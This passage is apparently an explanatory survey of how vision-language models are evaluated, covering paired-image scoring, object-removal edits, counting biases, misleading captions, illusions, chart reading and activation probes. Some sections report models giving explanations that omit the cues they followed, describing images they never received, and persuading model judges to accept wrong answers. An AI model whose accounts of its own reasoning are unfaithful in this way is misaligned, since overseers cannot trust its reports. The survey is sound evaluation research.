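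Kafle and colleagues doubted that balancing would work as a general remedy. They thought that balancing every kind of question in a large set of real photographs was infeasible and possibly counterproductive, since a system can make good use of real regularities. They preferred tests that correct for these regularities in the scoring or check whether a model can handle changes in them.

Each item in Winoground (2022) had two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "a car behind a bus" and "a bus behind a car". A model had to match each caption to its image, so recognising the objects was not enough. NaturalBench (2024) applied a similar design to questions about ordinary photographs. It started from pairs of captioned photographs that models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, had matched wrongly. ChatGPT then used the captions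 to write questions with different answers for the two photographs.

Suppose that photograph A shows the woman running towards a bus with open doors, and photograph B shows her standing beside a bus with closed doors. Two questions then have these correct answers:

| Question | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the woman running? | Yes | No |
| Are the bus doors closed? | No | Yes |

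*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes three ways to score such a set. Question accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both photographs. Image accuracy counts a photograph only if the model answers both questions about it correctly. The group score counts the set only if all four answers are correct.

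A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to a question for both photographs, so it is right once and wrong once. It scores 50% by item and 0% by group. A random guesser gets all four answers right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16.

| Strategy | Single items | Questions | Images | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to the first question, "no" to the second | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
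| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The second strategy gets everything right for photograph A and everything wrong for photograph B, so image accuracy alone would not expose it.

A group score well above zero is harder to interpret. A model could score 60% by reading the photographs perfectly in 60% of groups and ignoring them in the rest, which would give it an item score of 80%. It could also score 60% by always using the photographs but making random mistakes on 12% of items, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.60. Reporting the item score next to the group score helps to tell these cases apart.

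Real photographs also differ in many ways at once. If only photograph B were taken at night, a model could use the darkness to answer correctly about the doors. NaturalBench matches photographs by meaning and not necessarily by appearance, so a pass shows that the model used the images but not which part of them it used. To find that out, the tester has to change one thing in an image and keep the rest the same.

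### Hiding or replacing the object in question

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, made such edits when testing seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their main test was 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. The correct answer was "yes" for 149 of the 300.

Lan and colleagues first deleted image tokens at random before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points of accuracy, and the accuracy of two larger models did not decline steadily. But the vision encoder has already mixed information from different patches by this stage, as the researchers acknowledge, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may carry far more than a quarter of what was in the image.

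Lan and colleagues therefore also blacked out parts of the photographs. With three quarters of the picture black, the models still scored between 76% and 81% on POPE, compared with 94% to 98% on the full photographs. The researchers consider this drop disproportionately small. It is small partly because "no" remains the correct answer to half of the questions however much of the picture is black. In a version that also allowed the answer "unknown", the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 97% to 77%, but the share of present objects it reported, which is a better measure of how much it missed, fell from 95% to 58%.

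The more specific edits used only questions whose correct answer was "yes". In one edit, Lan and colleagues painted the named object black. In another, they covered the whole rectangle around it. In the third, they had Google's Gemini 3 replace the object with something unrelated and checked the results by hand, which left 117 usable images. These are the shares of "yes" answers on POPE:

| Model | Original | Object painted black | Rectangle covered | Object replaced |
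|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The first edit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a baseball glove painted black in the image still has the shape of a glove, so "yes" is a sensible answer. Even a black rectangle at the end of a fielder's arm probably hides a glove. Only replacing the object makes "no" clearly correct.

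When the object had been replaced, every "yes" was wrong, but the models answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. On unedited photographs that had never contained the object, the same six models wrongly answered "yes" only 1% to 12% of the time. Both results come from the version with an "unknown" option. The rest of the scene therefore seems to prompt the models to answer "yes" when the object would normally be there. With 117 images, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the ranking of the last four models is unreliable. Lan and colleagues did not report how people answer on the edited images, which would show whether some replacements were hard to recognise.

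A "yes" can be firm or hesitant, and Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

Δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. At zero, the two are equally likely. Otherwise "yes" is e^Δ times as likely as "no", so a margin of 5.12 means odds of about 167 to 1. These are the medians on the questions whose original answer was "yes":

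| Image | Median margin | Odds of "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.12 | 167 to 1 |
| Object painted black | 2.44 | 11 to 1 |
| Rectangle covered | 0.81 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Object replaced | 0.94 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Whole image black | 0.00 | 1 to 1 |

Replacing the object lowered the margin in 87% of cases, but often not by enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no". A tester who records only the final answers would miss this effect, though measuring the margin requires access to the model's probabilities.

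Lan and colleagues also had models list the objects in a photograph and measured how highly each model ranked the named object as the first token of its answer. The median rank was 85 for the original photographs and 458 after the replacement. They infer that models represent the object only weakly even when it is visible. A median rank of 85 is not enough evidence for that, because a list can begin with a number, a dash or any other object in the scene.

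With the whole image black, most of the models scored about 50% on POPE. Asadi and colleagues found high blind accuracy on other benchmarks, but blind accuracy depends on the kind of question, and it is hard to guess from the wording whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. Lan and colleagues' "no image" condition also used a black image, because some of the models do not accept a question without one. In the version with an "unknown" option, six of the seven models almost never answered "yes" when shown the black image. "No" is a reasonable answer to whether a black image contains a glove, and answering "no" every time scores 50% on POPE.

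POPE therefore does well on a check that many benchmarks fail, since models need the images to score highly. Lan and colleagues' heading "Vision is not Needed" contradicts their own result. Their edits cast doubt on whether the models need the object itself. A model that recognises a baseball game and infers a glove is using the image, but only coarsely, and a high POPE score does not show that it can do more.

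### Familiar things with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects. They added a third leg to a chicken and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked models to count the legs or stripes. Earlier benchmarks had often put a false statement in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording had misled the model. Vo and colleagues used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

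Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the main benchmark, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the one the researchers had predicted from the familiar version or the surrounding pattern.

| Task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg too many | 2.12% |
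| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2.26% |
| Elements of altered logos | 6.13% |
| Stars and stripes of altered flags | 9.25% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% |
| Pieces on altered chessboards | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |

The illusions raise the overall mean because they are yes/no questions and half of the images are originals. The other six tasks average 11.4%. The grids show that the problem extends beyond things learnt before the test. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, yet 56% of the wrong answers about the odd cell matched the pattern around it.

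In a yes/no version, the models answered questions such as whether an animal has four legs, with similar questions on the other subjects. They were right on 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones. The usual scoring would average these to about 63%, hiding how poorly the models did on the altered images. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right gives about 25%.

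To check whether the models were simply bad at counting, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, or changed them heavily where the image was a diagram, so that less of the picture suggested the familiar answer. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. The fall was almost twice as large as the rise, so many of the answers that stopped following the familiar version were still wrong. The familiar subject seems to bias models towards the usual number, but they also seem to miscount often without that bias. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, which suggests that some of the images are hard to judge quickly.

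The models improved very little when asked to double-check, when told to rely only on the image, or when shown examples of altered animals with the right answers. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy declined as the reasoning grew longer still. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% accuracy.

Newer models do much better. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) used 128 questions from the same benchmark and reported 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, none of which is its developer's flagship. The sample is small and the set-up differs from the original, so these figures are not directly comparable with 17.05%, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

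Zhang and colleagues later found that Qwen3.8-27B answered better with a more finely scaled view of the image and a step-by-step counting procedure. They then edited the model's weights to reproduce both effects, which raised its score to 91.1%. The change to the image processing alone raised the score to 78.4%, and the counting procedure added the rest. The failure that Vo and colleagues found is evidently not a permanent limit of such models. But Zhang and colleagues developed their changes partly on other questions from this benchmark, so the 91.1% score is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on other kinds of altered objects.

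### False text beside the image

In practice, images often come with text, such as a caption, a retrieved document or a user's description. A tester can make this text false without changing the image or the question. The right answer stays the same, so a grounded model should still give it.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) varied the text accompanying 499 pictures that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question for each image, along with true, false and irrelevant sentences. For the unusual pictures, the false sentence supported the answer that common sense would suggest. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

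| Model | Unusual picture only | With a false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse with a false sentence than with none, although the prompt told it to give the image priority. The other five models did better with a false sentence. Lai and Huang suggest that even false text can help a model make sense of an odd picture. The comparison is also flawed because only the prompts with text contained the instruction about priority. Common sense could answer the questions, so without the instruction some models may have given the usual answer without treating the question as one about the picture.

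The wording of the false text also affects accuracy a great deal. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new false sentences for 100 of the unusual pictures, and GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with them. With vaguer versions of the original false sentences, it scored higher than with no text. Anyone claiming that a model "resists misleading captions" therefore needs to specify who wrote the captions and how definite they were.

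GPT-5.1, which had scored 7.9%, scored 84.2% when Lai and Huang had it describe each picture before it received the text, and then weigh the description against the text in a second step. It scored 63.7% when the first step also included the text. The 7.9% therefore does not mean that GPT-5.1 could not see what was in the pictures. The best procedure varied by model. Kimi K2.5 did worse when the first step left out the text, and Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one prompt. False text could also lower scores on ordinary photographs, where GPT-5.1 fell from 64.0% with no text to 39.1% with false text.

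### Questions that need several images

Some benchmarks present several images and ask a question that supposedly requires all of them. Suppose a tester shows two photographs of a bus stop, taken ten minutes apart, and asks whether the bus has left. If the second photograph shows an empty stop, that photograph alone suggests the answer. Removing both photographs would not reveal this, because the model still needs the second one.

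In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in 19 public benchmarks. They first removed questions that four open models could all answer from a single image. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the rest independently, and a person resolved their disagreements. Of 32,688 questions, 21.2% could be answered from one image and another 3.0% from the text alone. These shares are approximate, since two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 82.3% of a sample.

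Cho and colleagues then greyed out the images to see what models could do with one at a time. They measured how much of the benefit of the images a single image provides:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only).

If a model scores 40% from the text, 70% with one image and 80% with all of them, ρ is 0.75. Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on the questions that Cho and colleagues had removed and 0.18 on those they kept. A gap was likely because they had chosen the questions for this property, but the result confirms the judgements on models that were not used to make them. The gap also remained when they replaced the hidden images with unrelated ones instead of grey, so it did not depend on the use of grey.

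For the remaining questions, Cho and colleagues compared the wrong answers three of the models gave with all the images visible to the answers they gave from each image alone. Between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched one of the single-image answers, whereas 46% to 53% would have matched if the wrong options had been chosen at random. The models therefore often seem to give the answer that one image suggests, even when they have all the images.

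Cho and colleagues link this to training that rewards only the final answer, because a correct answer based on one image then gets the same reward as a correct answer that combines several. They tested a training method that gives more credit to the parts of a response that no single image explains. It raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than five other methods did with the same data. The advantage was larger when all images were visible than when only one was.

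On 400 of the hardest questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. Cho and colleagues chose these questions because open models did badly on them, so we can infer little from the scores about how often the leading models fail on ordinary multi-image tasks. But these models still miss many questions that people have checked and judged to need more than one image.

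### How far a pass carries

Suppose a model passes all 100 pairs in which only the digits on a bus change. By Shieber's calculation, its true failure rate is probably below 3%, since a model that failed 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Together with the control edits that leave the digits alone, this result would be good evidence that the model's answers depend on the digits.

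The evidence covers changes of that kind, in photographs like those in the test. Vo and colleagues' results show that a model's accuracy on one kind of change can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. o4-mini counted the pieces correctly on 44.10% of the altered chessboards but the legs on only 0.18% of the altered animals, although both tasks required counting a few familiar things. A fire service would therefore need separate pairs for smoke, street signs and blocked exits.

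## Tests of single abilities and comparisons with human vision

Most benchmarks combine several abilities in one score. Suppose the photograph of the wet street also shows a clock and a timetable, and a tester asks how many minutes remain until the bus leaves. The model has to read two times and subtract one from the other. If it reads correctly with probability *s* and reasons correctly with probability *r*, and the two are independent, its accuracy is *s* × *r*. A model with *s* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.84 scores about 80%, and so does a model with *s* = 0.84 and *r* = 0.95. A bus company that only wants signs read should choose the better reader, but it cannot tell from the score which model that is.

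Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint in *BLINK* about the popular benchmarks of the time, including MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. They argued that these benchmarks mixed perception with knowledge and reasoning, and that the perception they required was mostly recognising what was in the picture. To show this, they had one model describe each image and gave only the description to a second model. The second model did well on MMBench, so a model could score highly there using only what a good caption contains.

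BLINK has 14 tasks, most of them hard to solve from a caption. In one, a model decides which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In another, it finds the point in a second photograph that matches a point marked in the first. People averaged 95.7%. GPT-4V, the best model in the original comparison, averaged 51.3%, and guessing would score 38.1%.

### Lines, circles and gaps

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler abilities with plain drawings. The models had to count how often two bent lines crossed, say whether two circles touched or overlapped, and name the circled letter in a word. They also had to count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured routes between two stations on a simplified subway map. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged about 58%. The best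 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 78%.

The title claims too much, since a blind model could not score 78% on these tasks, and the models scored almost perfectly when the researchers left more space between the shapes. The human standard is also weak, because the researchers expected people to score 100% but did not measure it, and people might well disagree about two circles that barely touch. Still, few people would have trouble with the crossings or the circled letter.

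Low image resolution cannot be the whole explanation, although it is a more plausible one because the vision encoder may lose a narrow gap within a patch. The researchers varied the size of the images and the thickness of the lines, and the models still failed when shapes overlapped or lay close together.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), by Gene Tangtartharakul, Katherine Storrs and colleagues, compared three leading models' scores on 51 tests with norms for healthy adults. The tests came from six clinical and experimental collections and were of the kind a neurologist might use after a stroke. The models were excellent at recognising objects, even a bear from its silhouette or a banana from its outline. They did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar shapes, separating overlapping shapes, and judging whether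 the gaps in two circles were in the same place. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the models reached the clinical threshold for a visual deficit on more than a dozen of the simple and intermediate tests.

That threshold means something different for a model. A doctor who saw such scores in a patient would usually expect trouble with recognising objects too, and Storrs says that the models' pattern is incredibly rare in people. The tests correctly show that the models did worse than healthy adults at these tasks, but a weakness or strength in one visual ability doesn't predict the others as it usually would in a person. For example, a model that recognises every make of fire engine may be unable to judge whether the gap between two parked cars is wide enough for one.

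Storrs suggests that training data contain many named objects but few captions that describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. If she is right, the deficits come from gaps in training, and developers could reduce these deficits. The preprint dates from April 2025, so its scores do not describe current models.

### Illusions

*Seeing Is Believing?* reports average scores of 93.30% for people and 69.23% for Gemini 3 Pro across 1,004 questions of six quite different kinds. It scored every answer twice, once with a program that looked for the chosen option in the format the prompt had requested, and once with GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether the response was correct. It also tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same questions without the images.

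| Kind of image | People | Gemini 3 Pro, scored by program | Gemini 3 Pro, scored by GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4 Turbo, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies, such as a six-fingered hand | 87.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% | 2.9% |
| Colour illusions | 85.6% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| Motion illusions | 100% | 69.9% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| Gestalt illusions | 96.6% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 35.0% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 98.8% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 61.1% |
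| Other illusions | 91.5% | 61.2% | 67.9% | 24.8% |

Gemini's 69.23% averages two scoring methods applied to the same responses. The program gives it 64.8% and the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives it 73.7%, a gap of about nine points. On motion illusions the gap is almost 30 points. If GPT-4.1-mini's scores are accurate, nearly all of Gemini's apparent deficit on these illusions comes from the format of its answers.

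A high score on motion illusions says little about a model's vision, since GPT-4 Turbo got 88.0% without being shown the images. Presumably the right answer to whether a printed pattern is moving is nearly always "no". The geometric illusions have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.2% on them, about as well as people, but anyone who has read about the famous illusions knows that the two lines are usually the same length. To find out whether a model compares the lines, the tester has to include pictures in which the lengths differ. When Vo and colleagues did this, the five models they tested, including o4-mini, averaged only about 51%.

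The gap on the anomalies is more convincing. Gemini's score changes by only one point with the scoring method and stays more than 40 points below the human score. GPT-4 Turbo scored far below the chance level of 28% without the images, so Gemini clearly uses them, but it still misses most of what is wrong in them. Reasoning instructions did not help the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark as a whole. It scored 55.0% with the normal prompt, 54.9% with a general instruction to reason step by step and 54.3% with a more detailed one.

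### Recognition by overall shape

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested whether more than 200 image-recognition networks could recognise objects by shape, as people do when they recognise a cat from its shadow. The German news agency dpa describes the study, published in iScience, in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed a texture such as fur without any outline, and others were filled with rows of small objects, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. The networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue.

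In a further experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the shapes easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

The answer format may explain part of that failure, as in Firestone's armadillo example, because a network that must choose a single label can't report both the cat and the crosses. The format cannot explain the result on plain black silhouettes, which have no texture to compete with the shape.

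*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* addresses this objection with a different design, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the outer contour showed the shape, five top-performing networks classified the picture correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People were correct in 87% of trials by shape and 56% by texture. People knew which of the two to report, which may have given them an advantage. But even if either answer counts as correct for the networks, they reach only about 61%, well below people's 87% for shape alone.

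None of this automatically applies to vision-language models, which can describe what they find. He's results give some reason for concern, because the networks she studied that were trained on images with text resemble the vision encoders in many of these models. Their overall accuracy was closer to people's than that of ordinary image networks, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be used alone.

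However, the chat models in the Auckland tests recognised silhouettes and outlines well. In a comparison of 86 image networks, SigLIP2 was among the best at distinguishing pictures of different objects that were made from the same local pieces and differed only in their arrangement. SigLIP2 belongs to a family of encoders that Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 use. He's study therefore justifies testing a vision-language model on silhouettes and cross-filled outlines, but it does not show that the model will fail.

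More training data also seems to narrow the gap. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* compared 50 people with over a thousand AI models on objects whose outlines were broken into disconnected pieces. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented. Most models performed near chance unless they had trained on extremely large sets of images. The biggest models, like people, did best when the fragments lay along the object's true contour, which suggests they had learnt to fill in gaps in a similar way.

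In a 2025 comparison on photographs with artificial obstructions, vision-language models recognised the most heavily covered objects better than people did, while most networks trained only on images did far worse. The comparison may be unfair to people, who had to respond quickly and might have done better with more time. But a camera system that must identify a half-hidden vehicle immediately faces much the same task, so the models' advantage is real for that purpose.

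### Reading a chart

Models have most clearly caught up with humans in reading. *CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers, each with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. A descriptive question might ask for the leftmost labelled tick on the horizontal axis, which requires finding and reading one number. For a chart with four coloured lines, a reasoning question might ask which method loses the most accuracy between the first and last measurements. The model then has to match the colours to the legend, estimate eight heights and compare four differences.

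| | People | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive questions | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Reasoning questions | 80.5% | 47.1% |

If all the questions were pooled, people would score about 90% and GPT-4o about 77%. That 13-point gap would hide a 33-point gap in reasoning. On the descriptive questions, models that could read individual tick labels often miscounted the total number of labelled ticks on both axes.

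In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, slightly above the human score. The model therefore roughly matches people's accuracy on questions about published charts that have short, checkable answers. These answers probably depend heavily on the images, as they did for the infographics that Ahmed and colleagues used. But people get about one in five of these questions wrong, so a hospital that wanted a model to read dosage charts would need a much higher standard than matching the human score.

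### Objects made of coloured blocks

A 3D reasoning benchmark from October 2026 is the clearest example of how to find the source of a failure. Most of its 13 tasks concern computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 connected cubes, which a model sees from two opposite sides. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had 30 volunteers answer one question from each task.

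People averaged 70.0%, so testers should measure human scores instead of assuming 100%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. Always giving the most common answer to each task would score 36.7%. The best models beat people by more than the margin of error on two tasks: deciding whether an object would fit into a container, and whether it had a column taller than a given height. The best model scored 90.0% on the column task, though always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.0%.

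The gap between people and models was largest on counting the blocks of every colour, where an answer was correct only if all the counts were right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, and the best model 7.2%. The human figure comes from only 30 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 79% and 98%, but even the low end is far above the best model's score.

The models miscounted individual colours, even with a simpler answer format. The researchers asked 12 open models about one colour at a time to check whether strict scoring explained the poor results, since one wrong count makes the whole answer wrong. For colours that were present in the object, the share of exact counts barely changed, from 32.5% to 33.2%.

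The researchers then changed the pictures and the training of one model, Qwen3.5-27B:

| Condition | All counts correct |
|---|---|
| Original 3D views | 3.0% |
| Original views, with gold and yellow treated as one colour | 6.0% |
| Same blocks as separate flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Flat tiles, with gold and yellow treated as one colour | 89.8% |
| Original views, after training on 800 similar examples | 68.6% |

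The model counted flat tiles quite well, and most of its remaining mistakes came from confusing gold with yellow. This is some progress over the results on the simple drawings of 2024, though the tiles were separate and the hardest shapes in those drawings overlapped. Colour confusion explains very little of the failure on the 3D views, and something about the 3D presentation causes most of it. In those views, blocks hide one another, and the model must avoid counting a block twice when it appears in both views. The flat tiles remove both difficulties at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

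The gain from training shows that the model could learn the task. But the 800 training examples came from the same generator as the test, so the 68.6% result is weak evidence about other kinds of objects. The new skill was also narrow. The trained model correctly identified an object's most common colours 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it was correct 40.8% of the time from the images, compared with 99.4% from the counts.

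Allowing more reasoning had mixed effects. Qwen3.5-27B counted the different colours correctly 49.0% of the time without written reasoning and 59.2% of the time when allowed 2,048 tokens of it. Accuracy on the total number of blocks, however, fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% at 4,096 tokens. The researchers read 44 examples of models reasoning towards a wrong answer and found that the model had misread the picture in 42 of them. Many of these failures would look like bad reasoning to someone who saw only the final answer, although the model had already misread the image.

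Answer format mattered much more when the question asked for the total number of blocks. The researchers made this question multiple choice, with five options, and deliberately always put the correct number in the middle. The open models' accuracy rose by 39.0 points on average, and random guessing among five options can account for at most 20 of those points. Without the images, Gemma 4 31B chose the middle option every time and scored 100%.

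## Explanations and internal representations as evidence

A tester who gets the answer "17" can ask the model how it knows. The model may cite white digits above the windscreen that read 17, but this reply does not show that the model received a photograph, because models can describe images that nobody sent.

### What written reasoning shows

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image often did not mention relying on clues in the question. The models described an image that would support their chosen answer, and the researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. Fluent reasoning therefore cannot by itself show that a model used the image. It is better evidence if someone checks it against the image and finds correct details that would be hard to guess, but this check amounts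 to a longer question-answering test.

Even correct details in an explanation may have played no part in the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) used 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already answered questions about correctly. When they added marks pointing to a wrong option, the model chose that option in 44 cases, and in 40 of these its reasoning did not mention the marks. When they also added a misleading sentence, the model chose the wrong option in 49 cases, but in all but six cases its reasoning mentioned at least one cue. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only eight of 48 pictures, though this rose to 24 with the sentence.

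Another way to check an explanation is to remove an object from the photograph and see whether the explanation had mentioned the objects that mattered. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 5,307 image pairs and eight open models. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the removal, the effect of the object is

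½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model switches completely. The study then correlated this effect with whether the model mentioned the object. On the two datasets, the average correlations were 0.13 and 0.20 for reasoning written before the answer, and 0.26 and 0.30 for explanations written afterwards. Even an ideal explanation might not reach 1, because an explanation either mentions an object or doesn't, while effects vary in size. Still, these correlations are too weak for a reader to infer from an explanation what the answer depended on.

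Writing out its reasoning can still help a model answer. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, asked four models which side of a picture had more red circles among partly hidden shapes. Writing out their reasoning raised the average share of matched image pairs that the models got entirely right from 21.0% to 61.8%. So a tester may have good reason to let a model write out its reasoning, without treating the text as a record of how it reached the answer.

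### Explanations that mislead a judge

Explanations can also distort scoring, because many evaluations use a second model as a judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this with 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to invent details. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen models then judged each answer, given the image but no answer key. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation.

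| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges were poor at rejecting wrong answers even without explanations, since a coin toss would reject half of them. A plain justification lowered their rejection rate by 12.7 points, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques lowered it no more on average, so explanations could mislead the judges without being manipulative.

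The judges also accepted more correct answers, which raises the possibility that the explanations helped them. Cai and colleagues tested this with two measures from signal detection theory. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *C* the share of correct answers rejected, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

discrimination = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*C*), and strictness = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*C*)].

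Calculated from the averages in the table, discrimination rises from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, and strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and found a clear drop in strictness but no clear change in discrimination, the ability to tell right from wrong. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would probably miss that they had become more lenient.

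Control conditions suggest that the content of the explanation matters. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from another question made them much stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given plausible explanations, but Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

The effect was smaller on 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93.2% of these correctly on their own, and persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Cai and colleagues also compared arguments written with and without access to the image and found almost no difference, but both kinds were based on reasoning from a model that had received the image, so the comparison does not show how judges respond to explanations invented without the image. A tester can avoid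 much of the problem by leaving out the explanation and having the judge compare the answer with a key.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for every token at each layer, or stage of processing. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some property from these activations. To find out whether a model registers bus numbers, researchers could record its activations for a thousand photographs of buses whose numbers are known, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. As *CueClash* (2026) explains, if a probe this simple succeeds, the property is available in the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

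*Mirage Probes* applies this method to a harder property, whether a model is ignoring an image that it has received. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewords a benchmark question in four ways without changing its meaning.
2. The model under study answers every version twice, once with the image and once without.
3. A program labels the reply given with the image. The reply counts as "mirage-like" if both replies give the same answer in very similar words. It counts as "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, expressed uncertainty or said that it could not answer. The program sets aside cases where the model invented an image but the two replies differ.
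4. If the versions of one question produce both labels, the researchers keep one reply of each kind. The two replies concern the same image and almost the same question, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.
5. The probe receives activations from the run with the image and predicts the label.

The simplest probe computes

*P*(mirage-like) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

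where **h** is the vector of activations, training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, such probes were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and 57% to 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The test questions came from three benchmarks, two of them medical.

A classifier given only the words of the replies scored between 45% and 67%. The activations therefore probably contain information that the words do not, but the advantage is modest. It is also uncertain in some cases, since the Ovis probe for one medical benchmark was trained on only 18 examples. In another comparison on that benchmark, using activations from a different part of the model, the probe scored 63.3% and the word classifier 66.7%, although the study reports that the probes always did better.

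A second kind of probe, which receives the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, scored between 71% and 97%. These activations include those for the model's written reply, and the label depends on how the replies with and without the image compare. The probe may therefore detect little more than whether the replies are alike, which the researchers had already measured to make the label.

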